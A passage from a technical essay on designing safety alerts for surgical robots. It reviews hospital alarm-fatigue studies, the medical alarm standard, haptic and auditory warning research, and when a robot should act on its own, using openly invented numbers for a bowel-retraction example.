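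Better sensors would solve only part of the problem. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, used video to assess alarms at a children's hospital. In intensive care, 75.6% of alarms reflected the child's true condition, but only 12.9% needed action. On the ward, the figures were 38.9% and 1.0%. Most intensive care alarms therefore occurred because a limit really had been crossed, but no action was needed. A robot with a perfect force sensor would also raise many needless alarms if harmless traction often exceeded the alarm limit.

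### How staff respond to so many alarms

Staff respond faster to some of these alarms than to others. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) draws on two months of alarm records from three Swedish emergency departments and interviews with 20 staff. The monitors produced 396,011 alarms, or about one every 30 seconds at the two larger hospitals and one every two minutes at the rural one. About 340,000 were for technical problems such as a loose sensor. Staff confirmed high-severity alarms, such as those for a stopped heart, after a median of 11 seconds, and the middle half of these times ran from 5 to 33 seconds. For low-severity alarms the median was 132 seconds, and the middle half ran from 15 seconds to almost 15 minutes.

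Staff responded to urgent alarms almost as quickly when there were more alarms overall. The median response time rose by 1 second for every 128 extra alarms an hour for high-severity alarms, and for every 4.8 extra alarms an hour for low-severity ones. If the relationship is linear, doubling the usual 120 alarms an hour at a larger hospital would add about 1 second to the high-severity median and 25 seconds to the low-severity one. One nurse compared the alarms to the boy who cried wolf, but other staff believed that they and their colleagues still reacted quickly to severe alarms, and the recorded response times support this.

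These times are a limited measure of response because someone confirms an alarm by pressing a button on the monitor, which does not show that they helped the patient. Johansson and colleagues also could not tell true alarms from false ones, so their result concerns the number of alarms rather than the share that were true.

*The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues, 2017) used camera images to study how nurses responded to alarms in a Dutch intensive care unit for newborns, where each infant had a private room. A camera photographed the doorway every five seconds, and a senior nurse later checked the images around each of 5,451 critical alarms from ten infants. For a typical infant, a nurse was already in the room for about a third of the alarms. When no nurse was there, one entered within 90 seconds after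 26% of alarms, and the median time for these responses was 55 seconds.

Nurses responded to only one critical alarm in four, but most of the alarms ended before a nurse could have arrived. The median low-oxygen alarm lasted 10 seconds and the median slow-heart alarm 6 seconds. Nurses saw each critical alarm on a handheld device, and the odds that they would come rose by 15% for every 20 seconds the alarm continued. Waiting to see whether an infant recovers may be good judgement, but researchers cannot tell it apart from alarm fatigue on video.

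Context also affects whether nurses respond to an alarm. In *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019), researchers followed nine nurses and asked about their reasons. The nurses decided not to respond to 67% of the alarms they heard from outside the room, most often because they were reassured by something they knew, such as that doctors were with the child. Of 207 responses in the study, 14 led to a clinical intervention.

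The longest delays appear in a larger video study from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, which Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) summarises. Of 11,745 alarms from 100 children, only 50 were actionable. The median response time was 10.4 minutes when the nurse was out of the room, but 1.2 minutes for alarms that signalled a lethal heart rhythm. HealthDay's *Nurse, What's Taking So Long* reports that nurses reached the 50 important alarms in about a minute on average. Nurses still responded much faster to the most serious type of alarm, even though more than 99% of all alarms needed no action.

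### Whether earlier false alarms slow later responses

Staff may respond slowly because they are busy or because they correctly judge that an alarm can wait, so slow responses alone do not demonstrate alarm fatigue. A better test is whether the same staff respond more slowly after more false alarms. Paine and colleagues found only two studies that compared alarm burden with response time.

Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children over 210 hours. They counted each child's nonactionable alarms in the two hours before a potentially critical alarm, then timed how long the nurse took to enter the room or look in. Modelled times come from a statistical curve they fitted to all the responses.

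| Nonactionable alarms in the past two hours | Intensive care, modelled | Intensive care, observed median | Ward, modelled | Ward, observed median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 min | 1.6 min | 7.7 min | 9.8 min |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 min | 6.3 min | 11.5 min | 11.6 min |
| 80 or more | 8.5 min | 16.0 min | 15.6 min | 8.3 min |

The modelled response times rise steadily in both settings, as alarm fatigue would produce. On the ward, however, the observed median was shortest after the most nonactionable alarms, and the increase came from the slowest responses. After 80 or more nonactionable alarms, a quarter of responses took longer than 57.6 minutes, compared with 17.8 minutes after fewer than 30. Only 58 alarms followed 80 or more nonactionable ones, so a few patients could have produced the pattern. The sample was also too small to adjust for the nurses' workload or how ill the children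 were.

In the other study, Paine and colleagues timed nurses' responses to low-oxygen alarms on an adult surgical ward. Nurses took 57.6 seconds to respond for the quarter of patients with the most alarms and 45.4 seconds for the quarter with the fewest. But the researchers found no association between response time and exposure to false alarms in particular. Frequent alarms could have slowed the nurses simply by giving them more to do.

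The larger Philadelphia study adds to the doubt. After adjusting for several characteristics of nurses and patients, it found that nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours had no effect on response time. Nurses responded faster if some of the child's earlier alarms had required intervention (a median of 5.5 minutes, compared with 10.7) and if they had only one patient rather than more than two (3.5 minutes, compared with 10.6). These results suggest that nurses learn which patients are in danger and go to them first, and that workload may explain much of what looked like fatigue in the smaller study.

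The available attempts to reduce false alarms have designs too weak to settle whether fewer alarms help. Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues (2018), in *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, asked 30 nurses and nursing assistants to care for mannequins in a simulator. Participants addressed 68.9% of the 18 alarms (about 12.4) with the default settings, and 86.7% of the 11 alarms (about 9.5) with settings that removed seven unimportant ones. Their behaviour may have hardly changed despite the higher percentage. Eight alarms in each version needed action, and if participants addressed all eight both times, they also addressed about half of the unimportant ones both times. The error rate fell from 9.5% to 2.6% of the alarms they addressed, which is better evidence that fewer alarms helped.

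Yousefinya, Torabizadeh and colleagues (2021) observed nurses in an Iranian intensive care unit for 100 hours before and 100 hours after training in alarm management (*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*). False alarms fell from 79.5% to 48.9% of the total, and effective responses rose from 38.9% to 46.9%. The study had no control group, and the training also taught nurses how to respond, so the fall in false alarms may not explain the better responses. The number of true alarms also rose from 141 to 262, which training is unlikely to cause, so the patients may have been sicker in the second period. Even if the higher share of true alarms caused the whole gain in effective responses, the gain was a modest 8 percentage points, although that share more than doubled.

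### Fatigue in questionnaires and death reports

Much of the research on alarm fatigue relies on nurses' reports of how they feel. In *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, Hohenwallner, Ufelmann and colleagues (2025) surveyed 70 nurses in Munich with a nine-item questionnaire. The average score was 17.7 out of 36, which they describe as moderate to high. Scores did not differ significantly by days worked or between nurses with more and less than a year's experience, but the smaller groups in these comparisons had very few nurses.

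There is no agreed measure of alarm fatigue. In this one, five items cover effects such as headaches and lost concentration, but the other four cover how well the ward manages alarms, for example whether staff regularly adjust the limits to each patient. These four account for nearly 8 of the 17.7 points, so a nurse on a ward with poor alarm management could score fairly high without feeling tired of alarms.

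In the Brazilian survey *Barriers to managing clinical alarms in intensive care units*, 84.8% of nurses and 69.5% of nursing technicians said that frequent false alarms reduce attention or response. These answers show a widespread belief, but they do not measure how many seconds staff lose or how many alarms they miss. The nurses studied by Joshi and colleagues did not feel that they received more alarms than they could handle, yet for most of their critical alarms, nobody entered the room within 90 seconds. Nurses' perceptions can therefore differ from their behaviour, so a survey is a poor substitute for timing their responses.

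The evidence that alarm fatigue leads to injury comes mainly from individual deaths. Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died in 2010 after several low heart rate alarms that nobody working on the unit recalled hearing. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. This is plausible, but they inferred fatigue from the nurses' failure to recall the alarms, which heavy workload or distance from the monitor could also explain.

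Shanmugham and colleagues cite 566 alarm-related deaths reported by the FDA. A death can be alarm-related because someone switched the alarm off or the device never sounded, so the total does not show how many people died because staff ignored alarms. Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, describe two such deaths. In one, staff turned off the alarms after an operation and did not turn them back on, and in the other, the monitoring equipment was off. Fatigue may have led someone to switch off the alarms or the equipment, but neither patient died because a nurse ignored a sounding alarm. The review includes 13 studies regardless of quality, and many of the findings are nurses' own reports.

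Strong evidence shows that most hospital alarms need no action and that staff leave many unanswered. The evidence that earlier false alarms slow responses is weaker and conflicting, and none of these studies measured how many injuries resulted from the delay. Alarm fatigue may well kill patients, but these studies do not establish that it does.

### How people adjust to an unreliable warning

Laboratory experiments give more direct evidence of cause because researchers can control the share of false alarms. Bonafide and colleagues cite two such experiments from 1995, in which people quickly learned to ignore alarms or respond more slowly when many were false. One examined probability matching, in which people respond to about the same share of alarms as they expect to be true.

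For a rare failure, strict probability matching would make almost any alert useless. At the 2-newton threshold in the table above, the surgeon would respond to 1 alert in 160. Even at 3 newtons, 43% of alerts are true, so the surgeon would respond to 43% of them and be in time for 10% of those, preventing about 4% of tears. The hospital results suggest that professionals do not match probabilities when they recognise that an alarm signals a deadly problem, but they may do so when the consequences are less obvious.

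A warning system also affects what people do while it is silent. Psychologists call acting on a warning "compliance" and assuming that no warning means no problem "reliance". False alarms mainly weaken compliance, whereas a monitor that rarely misses a failure encourages reliance. In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had people monitor an automated system while doing other flight tasks. Those whose system was consistently reliable noticed fewer of its failures than those whose system varied in reliability.

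Lowering a robot's alarm threshold could therefore do harm in two ways. The surgeon would hear more false alarms and might respond to alarms less often. Because the monitor would miss fewer failures, the surgeon might also watch the tissue less closely and overlook the failures it still missed, such as misidentified anatomy.

In 2007 the psychologists Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled results from 20 studies of imperfect diagnostic aids and estimated that people did better without an aid when its reliability was below about 70%.

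This figure is hard to apply to a surgical robot, because overall reliability is a poor measure of a monitor for rare failures. With one failure in 1,000 subtasks, the monitor with a 10% false alarm rate is right 90% of the time and easily passes the test, although only 1 in 101 of its alerts is true. A monitor that never sounded would be right 99.9% of the time and would prevent no harm. Reliability also counts a missed failure, which may injure the patient, the same as a false alarm, which may waste five seconds.

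Whether an alert is better than no aid also depends on the task, so a fixed cut-off of 70% cannot always be right. A surgeon who is watching the gripper closely may gain little from an alert and be distracted by false ones. A surgeon who is cutting with another instrument has no other way to notice a slow increase in tension, so even a poor alert might be better than none.

### One robot and one supervisor

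Paine and colleagues left operating rooms out of their review because an anaesthetist is usually already with the patient, and because staffing and equipment differ from those on a ward. The same differences apply to a surgeon who supervises a robot. Philadelphia nurses took 10 minutes to respond partly because they were in other rooms with other patients. A supervising surgeon has one patient and one robot, and can often check an alert by glancing at the screen. Swedish staff also complained that nobody was clearly responsible for the alarms, a problem that having a single supervisor would avoid.

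Alarms are already frequent in operating rooms. OpenAnesthesia's *Clinical alarms and alarm fatigue* cites a study of planned heart operations in which the patient monitor and anaesthesia workstation together produced 1.2 alarms a minute, 80% of which had no consequence for treatment. The study, *The wolf is crying in the operating room* (Schmid, Göpfert and colleagues, 2011), covered 25 consecutive patients, according to the conference report *Patient monitor and ventilation workstation alarming patterns during cardiac surgery* (2009). At 1.2 alarms a minute, a three-hour operation would have 216. Some of the alarms that didn't affect treatment were probably correct and expected, since anaesthetists' deliberate actions often set off alarms.

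One alarm in five affecting treatment is a much better record than 1 in 101, but a robot's alerts would still reach a team that already hears an alarm nearly every minute. At 1.7 false alarms per operation, the robot would add little to the noise, but the surgeon would need to pick out its alert from sounds meant for the anaesthetist. The alert's look and sound can help with this, but they cannot reduce the number of false alerts.

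Having only one robot keeps the number of alerts low but doesn't increase the share that are correct. Da Vinci surgeons now see a troubleshooting alert in about 2.5% of operations. If a monitor had a 10% false alarm rate in each of 17 independent steps, 83% of operations would have at least one false alarm. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2019) warns that false alarms may lead users to mistrust later alarms from the same or similar devices, especially when workload is high. Unreliable force alerts could therefore lead surgeons to mistrust reliable position alerts from the same robot, especially during the hardest part of an operation.

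The surgeon also has much less time than a nurse. On the adult ward, nurses took 12 seconds longer to respond for patients with the most alarms than for those with the fewest, a delay that would matter little for many of those patients. In the bowel example, the lead time is only 2.7 seconds. If repeated false alarms raised the surgeon's median response time from 2.5 to 3.5 seconds, the chance of responding in time would fall from 33% to 13%. Even a delay as small as the one in the Swedish high-severity figures could matter here.

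None of the hospital studies tested surgeons with a robot that repeatedly raised false alarms, so it is unknown how much, if at all, false alarms slow surgeons' responses. A hospital would learn little about this from routine use, because a true alert might come only once in 59 operations. The hospital would have to stage failures in a simulator, with false alarms as frequent as in the operating room, to find out whether surgeons still respond after months of false alarms.

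## What an alert should look, sound and feel like

A better signal can shorten the time a surgeon needs to notice an alert, understand it and decide what to do, but it cannot make the monitor more accurate or help it detect a fault sooner. In the bowel example, cutting the median response time from 2.5 to 2 seconds would raise the chance of responding in time from 33% to 50%.

### Who should receive it

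An alert should normally go to the person who can correct the fault fastest. If a gripper is pulling too hard, that is the surgeon, provided its controls are within the surgeon's reach. If two robot arms are about to collide outside the patient, it is the bedside assistant, and if the patient starts to move, it is the anaesthetist. There seem to be no experiments that send the same robot alert to different members of the team, so these choices rest on reasoning.

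Passing an alert from one person to another takes time. *International Telepresence‐Assisted Robotic Colorectal Surgery Using the da Vinci 5 System* describes an operation in which a mentor in another country watched the robot's on-screen force gauge and advised the surgeon. A backup surgeon in the room helped turn the advice into movements. Relayed advice can correct a pull that has been slightly too strong for a minute, but it is too slow to prevent a tear that is seconds away. In the bowel example, a one-second relay would reduce the chance of responding in time from 33% to 3%.

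Sending every alert to everyone avoids the need to relay it, but each person may then assume that someone else is dealing with it. It is safer to send the alert to one named person, and to a second only if the first does not answer.

### Touch

The best evidence that warnings change what surgeons do comes from vibration and force feedback, though it is indirect because people held or steered the instruments. In *A "Smart" Force-Limiting Instrument for Microsurgery*, Marcus, Payne and colleagues (2016) built a hand-held dissector that vibrates when the force at its tip exceeds 0.3 newtons. Twelve novices used it to hold back tissue in a model brain, six with the vibration on and six with it off. The median peak force was 0.64 newtons with vibration and 4.58 without, and the time above the limit was 8.8 seconds compared with 96.9. One surgical trainee then operated on a live pig's brain, switching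 the vibration on or off every 30 seconds. The force was above the limit for a median of 1.2 seconds per period with vibration and 16.6 without.

Peak forces still exceeded 0.3 newtons with the vibration on, so the warning made violations shorter and milder but did not prevent them. Such a warning protects a patient only if the limit is well below the force that causes injury.

Force feedback pushes back on the surgeon's hands in proportion to the force at the instrument's tip, so the surgeon feels it continuously, not only at a limit. In *Novel force feedback technology improves suturing in robotic-assisted surgery*, Servais, Rashidi and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 29 surgeons with little robotic experience to suture on a da Vinci 5 with or without feedback. Feedback lowered the mean force from 2.53 to 1.96 newtons. It also halved the average number of errors per exercise, from 0.88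 to 0.44, mainly because fewer sutures frayed or broke. Employees of the robot's manufacturer co-wrote the study. In *Impact of haptic feedback on applied intracorporeal forces*, Miller, Braun and colleagues (2020) had novices use another robot to draw a circle on paper as gently as they could. Feedback cut the median peak force from 6.43 to 3.57 newtons, according to *Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in robotic surgery*.

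Experienced surgeons may gain much less from haptic feedback than novices do. Bergholz, Ferle and Weber (2023) pooled 56 studies in *The benefits of haptic feedback in robot assisted surgery and their moderators*. Feedback reduced force by 0.98 standard deviations among people without surgical training, 0.68 among novices and 0.15 among experts. The 95% interval for experts ran from −0.18 to 0.47, so the true effect could be zero. Experts may already judge force well by watching the tissue stretch, but this helps only while they are looking at the tissue, and a supervising surgeon may not be.

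Touch alerts also have a drawback when the robot holds an instrument by itself. Marcus and colleagues argue that vibration suits two-handed work because surgeons can feel which instrument has passed its limit. In the bowel example, however, the robot controls the gripper while the surgeon steers the cutting instrument. A vibration in the surgeon's controls could make the surgeon ease off the cutting instrument while the gripper keeps pulling.

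### Sight and sound

A mark in the surgeon's view can point to the gripper, but it may cover anatomy, and a surgeon concentrating on the cutting site may overlook it. Force readings are also hard to use. *Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in robotic surgery* notes that surgeons often struggle to relate the displayed force to what the tissue experiences. A small mark at the edge of the view, on the gripper's side, would show where the gripper is without hiding much.

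A surgeon can hear an alert while looking elsewhere. In *Evaluation of Haptic Feedback on Bimanually Teleoperated Laparoscopy for Endometriosis Surgery*, researchers added a high-pitched tone at 1.75 newtons because some users of their robot paid little attention to excessive forces. They chose the limit so that highly skilled operators could finish the exercise without setting off the tone. This is a sensible way to set a limit, but users can't tell from such a tone how far the force has exceeded it.

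Staff also have to tell a new tone apart from the other alarms in the room. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* (Fernandes, Miles and Lucena, 2020) cites a finding that operating room staff could identify only 10 to 15 of the 26 alarms they heard. Sound is therefore better for getting attention and a visual mark is better for explaining the problem, which is a reason to use both.

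### What the medical alarm standard requires

Manufacturers of medical equipment usually design alarms to IEC 60601-1-8, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission. According to BSI's *Medical electrical equipment*, they decide whether a device needs alarms and what should trigger them. But if they rely on a warning to control a risk, the standard's rules apply to that warning. The base text, IEC (2006), sets an alarm's priority by how bad the harm could be and how soon it could begin.

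| Possible harm if nobody responds | Immediate | Prompt | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or irreversible injury | High | High | Medium |
| Reversible injury | High | Medium | Low |
| Minor injury or discomfort | Medium | Low | Low, or no alarm |

"Immediate" means that harm can develop faster than people can usually prevent it. *Subclause 6.1.2*, a guide to the reasoning behind these priorities, puts this at seconds to several minutes. By that measure, even the dropped block with 14.4 seconds of warning is an immediate problem, and an alert about a repairable bowel tear would have high priority. The guide also advises manufacturers to reserve high priority for the few conditions that need a response within seconds to a couple of minutes. A robot's force alert fits that description when it is true, but if a monitor is right only once in 101 times, most of its high-priority alarms would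 be false.

An alert's priority determines its signal. A high-priority light flashes red about twice a second, a medium-priority one flashes yellow more slowly, and a low-priority one stays on in yellow or cyan. If staff need the light to find the right device, they must be able to recognise its priority from 4 metres away. Text or a symbol readable from the operator's position must also identify the specific problem. A surgeon looking into a console's viewer cannot see a light on the robot, so the signal has to appear inside the viewer.

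The high-priority sound has ten pulses in two groups of five. With the shortest timings in the 2006 text, it lasts about 1.75 seconds, slightly longer than the average warning before a sudden jump. The surgeon can react before it ends, but the first five pulses alone take about 0.7 seconds. After all ten pulses, the sound pauses for at least 2.5 seconds before it repeats, so in the bowel example, a surgeon who missed it the first time would hear it again only after the tissue had torn.

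Staff must be able to silence an alarm, for a limited time or indefinitely, and the equipment must show that they have done so. Silencing one alarm must not affect the others. If a device lets staff turn off all its alarms indefinitely, it must give periodic reminders, and only the hospital can enable this option. An amendment, IEC (2020), adds rules for systems that send alarms to several people. Each recipient can accept or reject responsibility, and if nobody answers within a set period, the system can redirect the alarm to someone else.

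The rules on delay suit patient monitors better than robots. Instructions for use must mention any delay in determining that a problem exists, but manufacturers have to give figures for the total delay only if the mean exceeds 5 seconds or the maximum exceeds 10. A robot's alerts could arrive 4 seconds late on average, too late to warn of any sudden jump, and still fall below the 5-second threshold.

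### Sounds that people recognise

Before 2020, the standard's alarm sounds were eight short melodies, one for each type of problem, such as ventilation or drug delivery. They had the same rhythm and usually the same tone quality. Judy Edworthy, the psychologist who led the project to replace them, explains in *Making it easier to listen to clinical alarms* (2023) that nobody tested the melodies on listeners before they became part of the standard, and that people in a later experiment still struggled to identify them after ten rounds of practice.

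The replacements are auditory icons, which are everyday sounds that suggest the problem, such as breathing for ventilation. People identified at least 80% of them after hearing each one once. Listeners surrounded by eight loudspeakers picked the one an icon came from 75% of the time, with hospital noise in the background and arithmetic to do. They did about as well with the old melodies only when they had silence and no other task. In a simulation, anaesthetists and nurses responded faster and more accurately with the icons.

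*Responding to clinical alarms in unfolding simulated clinical scenarios* (Edworthy, Talbot and Martin, 2025) measured the time icons save by having 83 volunteers identify three different alarms while doing a memory task on a computer. With icons, volunteers took about 2.9 seconds and identified 10.7 of the 12 alarms in a scenario, compared with 3.6 seconds and 9.6 alarms with tones based on the old standard. If a surgeon saved the same 0.7 seconds in the bowel example, the chance of responding in time would rise from 33% to 58%. The real gain is probably smaller, because the volunteers had to choose between three alarms and click a box. They were also mostly young adults taking part online, not clinicians.

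None of the standard's eight categories is specific to a robot pulling too hard, so its alert would fall under "general", whose icon is an attention-getting sound with no specific meaning. A manufacturer could design a new icon, perhaps the creak of a rope under load, and test it on surgeons. This may take several attempts, since *Improved pointer in auditory alarms enhances response accuracy* (2025) notes that intuitive icons are hard to design.

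Alerts can also be spoken. Edworthy and colleagues cite studies in which spoken alarms and speeded-up speech did better than icons. The standard's committees rejected speech partly because one language would not suit a worldwide standard and because patients and visitors would understand it. These objections matter less in an operating room, where the staff usually share a language and the patient is often unconscious. The standard still allows spoken alarms if the manufacturer tests them in realistic use.

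### One warning or several

A warning that starts below the limit appears to work better than a single warning at the limit. In *Can you feel the force just right?*, von Bechtolsheim, Bielert and colleagues (2024) asked 57 people, including 15 surgeons, to suture with hand-held keyhole instruments on a bench-top trainer. Each person sutured with three vibration patterns and with no vibration, in random order.

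| Vibration | Mean force | Peak force | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 N | 2.39 N | 331 s |
| Double pulse above 2 N | 0.65 N | 2.40 N | 331 s |
| Single pulse at 1.5 N, double pulse above 2 N | 0.61 N | 2.11 N | 335 s |
| Rising with the force from 0.14 N, double pulse at 2 N | 0.55 N | 2.08 N | 358 s |

The single warning at 2 newtons had no effect on peak force, but the two patterns that started earlier reduced it by 12% and 13%. Errors and times did not differ significantly. In an easier task, where average peak forces stayed below 2 newtons, no pattern made a clear difference to the group as a whole.

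Marcus and colleagues' single warning had a large effect, probably because its force limit was far below the peak forces that novices reached without it. A low limit gives early notice, as a graded warning does, but it would cause many false alarms in a robot that holds tissue firmly.

A two-stage alert could give early notice without making every alert urgent. With the invented numbers for the bowel, a quiet caution at 2 newtons would be right once in 160 times, and a loud warning at 3 newtons once in 2.3 times. A surgeon who reacted only to the warning would have a 10% chance of responding in time. If the caution made the surgeon glance at the gripper, and we assume this would halve the median response time to the warning, the chance would be 53%.

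Alerts can also show how likely they are to be false. Fernandes and colleagues wrote software that estimates this from four clues, such as a low sensor battery or a patient who has just changed position in bed. They tested it on simulated alarms with no staff responding, so the effect of such labels on behaviour is unknown. A robot's software could use similar clues, such as a smeared camera lens. But if only 1 alert in 101 is true, an accurate label would read "99% likely to be false". Many surgeons would ignore an alert with that label, even though a five-second check can be worthwhile at those odds.

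### What it should say

An alert's words should name the problem, the place and, if possible, a remedy. "Robot error" would leave the surgeon to find all three while the tissue stretches. A reading in newtons would not help much either, since "Bowel pull high" is quicker to understand than "2.8 N". In *Design and Validation of a Grasping Force Measuring Vibrotactile Feedback Add-On*, one of two expert surgeons pointed out that surgeons are not used to estimating force and would want only one or two settings for the force limit.

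A suggested action is harder to justify. For *Are we developing the right intraoperative AI assistance?*, Badaloni, Kuiper and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 surgeons, who rated the usefulness of risk detection at 4.45 and of guidance on decisions at 3.51. These ratings are opinions, and 79.2% of the surgeons had never used such tools during an operation. Suggested actions also create a risk of automation bias, because surgeons may follow one that is wrong.

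The risk of suggesting an action depends on how easily the surgeon can undo it. The remote mentor advised releasing tension for a moment, gripping the tissue at a different point and pulling in another direction. Releasing tension is usually easy to reverse, so an alert can reasonably suggest it. A new grip could damage the tissue if the software has misidentified it, so the surgeon should make that choice without a prompt.

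### Reducing the number of alerts

Hospitals have tried several ways to reduce the number of alarms, and each would have a drawback if used in a robot. According to the reviews that Fernandes and colleagues cite, delaying alarms cut false ones by 25% to 67%, and various interventions cut total alarms by 18.5% to 89%. The table also draws on the recovery room trial and the nursing simulation described earlier.

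| Change | Effect on alarms | Effect on response or safety | Price in lead time for a robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaying the alarm | 25% to 67% fewer false alarms | Not reported | A 5 s delay uses up all of a 1.7 s warning and leaves 9.4 s of a 14.4 s one |
| Widening the limit | 61% fewer alarms in the recovery room | More patients had a lasting shortage of oxygen (6% against 2%) | 0.5 s for each 0.5 N in the bowel example |
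| Removing unimportant alarms | 11 instead of 18 in the simulation | The error rate fell from 9.5% to 2.6% | None, if the remaining alerts cover every real fault |

The size of these reductions says little about safety, as the recovery room trial shows.

For sudden faults, delaying an alert is worse than raising its limit. Suppose the alert sounds when the pull on the bowel reaches 2.3 newtons, and the bowel tears at 5. Raising the limit by 0.5 newtons cuts the warning time by 19%, however fast the pull grows. A half-second delay also cuts it by 19% if the pull grows by 1 newton per second. But if the pull grows by 10 newtons per second, the warning time is only 0.27 seconds, so the delayed alert sounds after the bowel has torn.

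Setting a limit for each patient may reduce false alarms without shortening the average lead time. The alarm standard already allows limits based on the patient's current state, such as 1.2 times the present heart rate. A robot could likewise measure the usual pull in each patient and sound an alarm at 0.5 newtons above it. If this halved the spread in harmless pulls from 0.5 to 0.25 newtons, false alarms would fall from 16% of retractions, with a fixed limit of 2 newtons, to 2.3%, and the average lead time would still be 3 seconds. But if a robot had been pulling too hard from the start, its limit would be based on that excessive pull, so individual limits also need a fixed maximum.

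Duplicates are the easiest alerts to remove. If one strong pull triggers a force alert, a position alert and an uncertainty alert, the surgeon needs only one of them. The standard permits software to suppress an alarm when a related one of higher priority has just sounded. This doesn't delay the warning as long as the first alert sounds immediately, but the software must not suppress an alert about a separate fault.

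### An example for a robot that holds tissue

The specification below is for the robot in the bowel example. Its numbers are invented because surgeons still lack agreed force limits for most tissues. The review *Tool-tissue forces in surgery* recommends establishing these limits. The bowel again tears at 5 newtons, and the highest pull in each harmless retraction averages 1.5 newtons, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The robot now increases its pull by no more than 0.25 newtons per second.

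| Pull | Signal | Words | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 N | White bar at the edge of the view, no sound | "Bowel pull rising" | Surgeon |
| 2.8 N | Flashing red mark on the gripper's side of the view, with a high-priority sound | "Bowel pull high: slacken left gripper" | Surgeon, then also the bedside assistant after 2 s without an answer |
| 4.0 N | Red mark and sound continue | "Robot is slackening bowel" | Surgeon and assistant |

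The bar is white because a steady yellow light means a low-priority alarm in the standard, and the surgeon does not have to act at this stage. The red warning appears 8.8 seconds before a tear. With a median response time of 3.5 seconds and 0.7 seconds for the arm to slow down, about 95% of responses would come in time. About 1 in 215 harmless retractions would trigger the warning. If one retraction in 1,000 would otherwise end in a tear, between one in five and one in six warnings would be correct.

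The surgeon can slacken the gripper with a foot pedal, without letting go of the other instrument. A separate button silences the sound for this alarm only. It does not cancel the last stage, because silencing the alarm does not reduce the pull on the bowel. The warning ends when the pull drops below 2.1 newtons, so it does not flicker on and off near the limit.

If nobody acts, the robot automatically slackens the pull when it reaches 4 newtons, 4.8 seconds after the warning. The surgeon would act before then about 74% of the time. The assistant, who receives the alert two seconds after the surgeon, would do so only about a third of the time, but would at least be watching when the bowel drops back toward the cutting site.

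Giving this much warning slows the robot, which now needs 6 seconds to build up an ordinary pull of 1.5 newtons, compared with 1.5 seconds before. The speed limit controls only the robot's own movements, so the pull can grow faster if the patient's breathing or a snag stretches the bowel. The automatic release works only if the pull grows by no more than about 1.4 newtons per second.

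## When the robot should act before a clinician answers

If the robot responds to a violation by itself, the surgeon's response time *R* no longer matters, and the condition *L* ≥ *R* + *S* becomes *L* ≥ *S*, where *S* is the stopping time. In the original bowel example, the pull grows by 1 newton per second and the bowel tears at 5 newtons. An alert at 4 newtons leaves the surgeon one second, which is almost never enough. An arm like Yee and colleagues' loses most of its speed in about 0.7 seconds, so an automatic response at 4 newtons can still prevent the tear.

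Because the robot can wait longer, it also responds less often when nothing is wrong. An alert at 2 newtons sounds in 16% of harmless retractions. If the forces in harmless retractions follow the same bell curve as before, only about 1 in 3.5 million reaches 4 newtons. Real retractions probably reach extreme forces more often than that, but the robot should still respond to far fewer harmless ones than the alert does.

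Monitors that detect a failure only after it begins also become more useful when the robot can act without waiting for a clinician. Huang and colleagues' monitor detected stuck tissue 0.34 seconds after the failure began. A robot that reacted at once would have nearly stopped pulling about one second after onset. With a median response time of 2.5 seconds, a surgeon would typically reach the same point 3.5 seconds after onset.

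### What the robot can do by itself

A robot has several possible responses, and each has a different drawback in the bowel example.

| Response | In the bowel example | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Block motion at a boundary | The arm cannot move past a set line | It does not relieve a pull that is already too strong |
| Slow down | The pull grows more gradually | The pull still grows |
| Hold still | The gripper stays where it is | The bowel stays under tension while the patient breathes |
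| Ease the force | The gripper gives way until the pull drops | The bowel may fall toward the surgeon's blade |
| Retract | The gripper opens and the arm withdraws | If the jaws stay shut, the arm tears the bowel |
| Pause until a human approves | The robot waits in one of the states above | The operation waits too |

Slowing down deserves more attention because it gives the surgeon time to respond. Suppose the alert sounds at 2.3 newtons and the robot immediately cuts its pulling speed to a quarter. Allowing for the arm's slow response, the bowel would tear after about 10 seconds instead of 2.7. If the surgeon's median response time is 2.5 seconds, the chance of responding in time rises from 33% to over 99%. A false alarm slows the robot for only a few seconds. Slowing down doesn't help if the patient's breathing, rather than the robot, is stretching the bowel.

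### Enforcing a boundary

Surgical engineers have long used virtual fixtures, which are software boundaries that guide a robot along a path or keep it out of a region. *Anatomical Mesh-Based Virtual Fixtures for Surgical Robots* (2020) describes a simple way to keep a robot out of a region. The software represents the region's boundary as a flat surface, calculates the instrument tip's distance from it, and selects the movement that most closely matches the surgeon's command without crossing the surface.

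A wall alone is not enough for an arm that takes time to stop. A better rule slows the arm as it approaches. Let *h* be the distance to the wall and *v* the speed toward it. The rule is

*v* ≤ *γh*

where *γ* is a constant that the designer chooses. The software repeats the same steps many times a second:

1. It measures *h*.
2. It takes the movement that the surgeon or the control program has requested and calculates how fast this would close the gap.
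3. If that speed is no more than *γh*, it sends the command on unchanged.
4. If the speed is higher, it reduces the part of the movement that points at the wall to *γh* and leaves any sideways movement alone.

With *γ* = 1 per second, the tip may approach at 50 millimetres per second from 50 millimetres away, at 10 millimetres per second from 10 millimetres away, and not at all once it reaches the wall. Engineers call *h* a control barrier function when the robot always has an available movement that obeys such a rule. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) uses this linear version for robots that move among obstacles.

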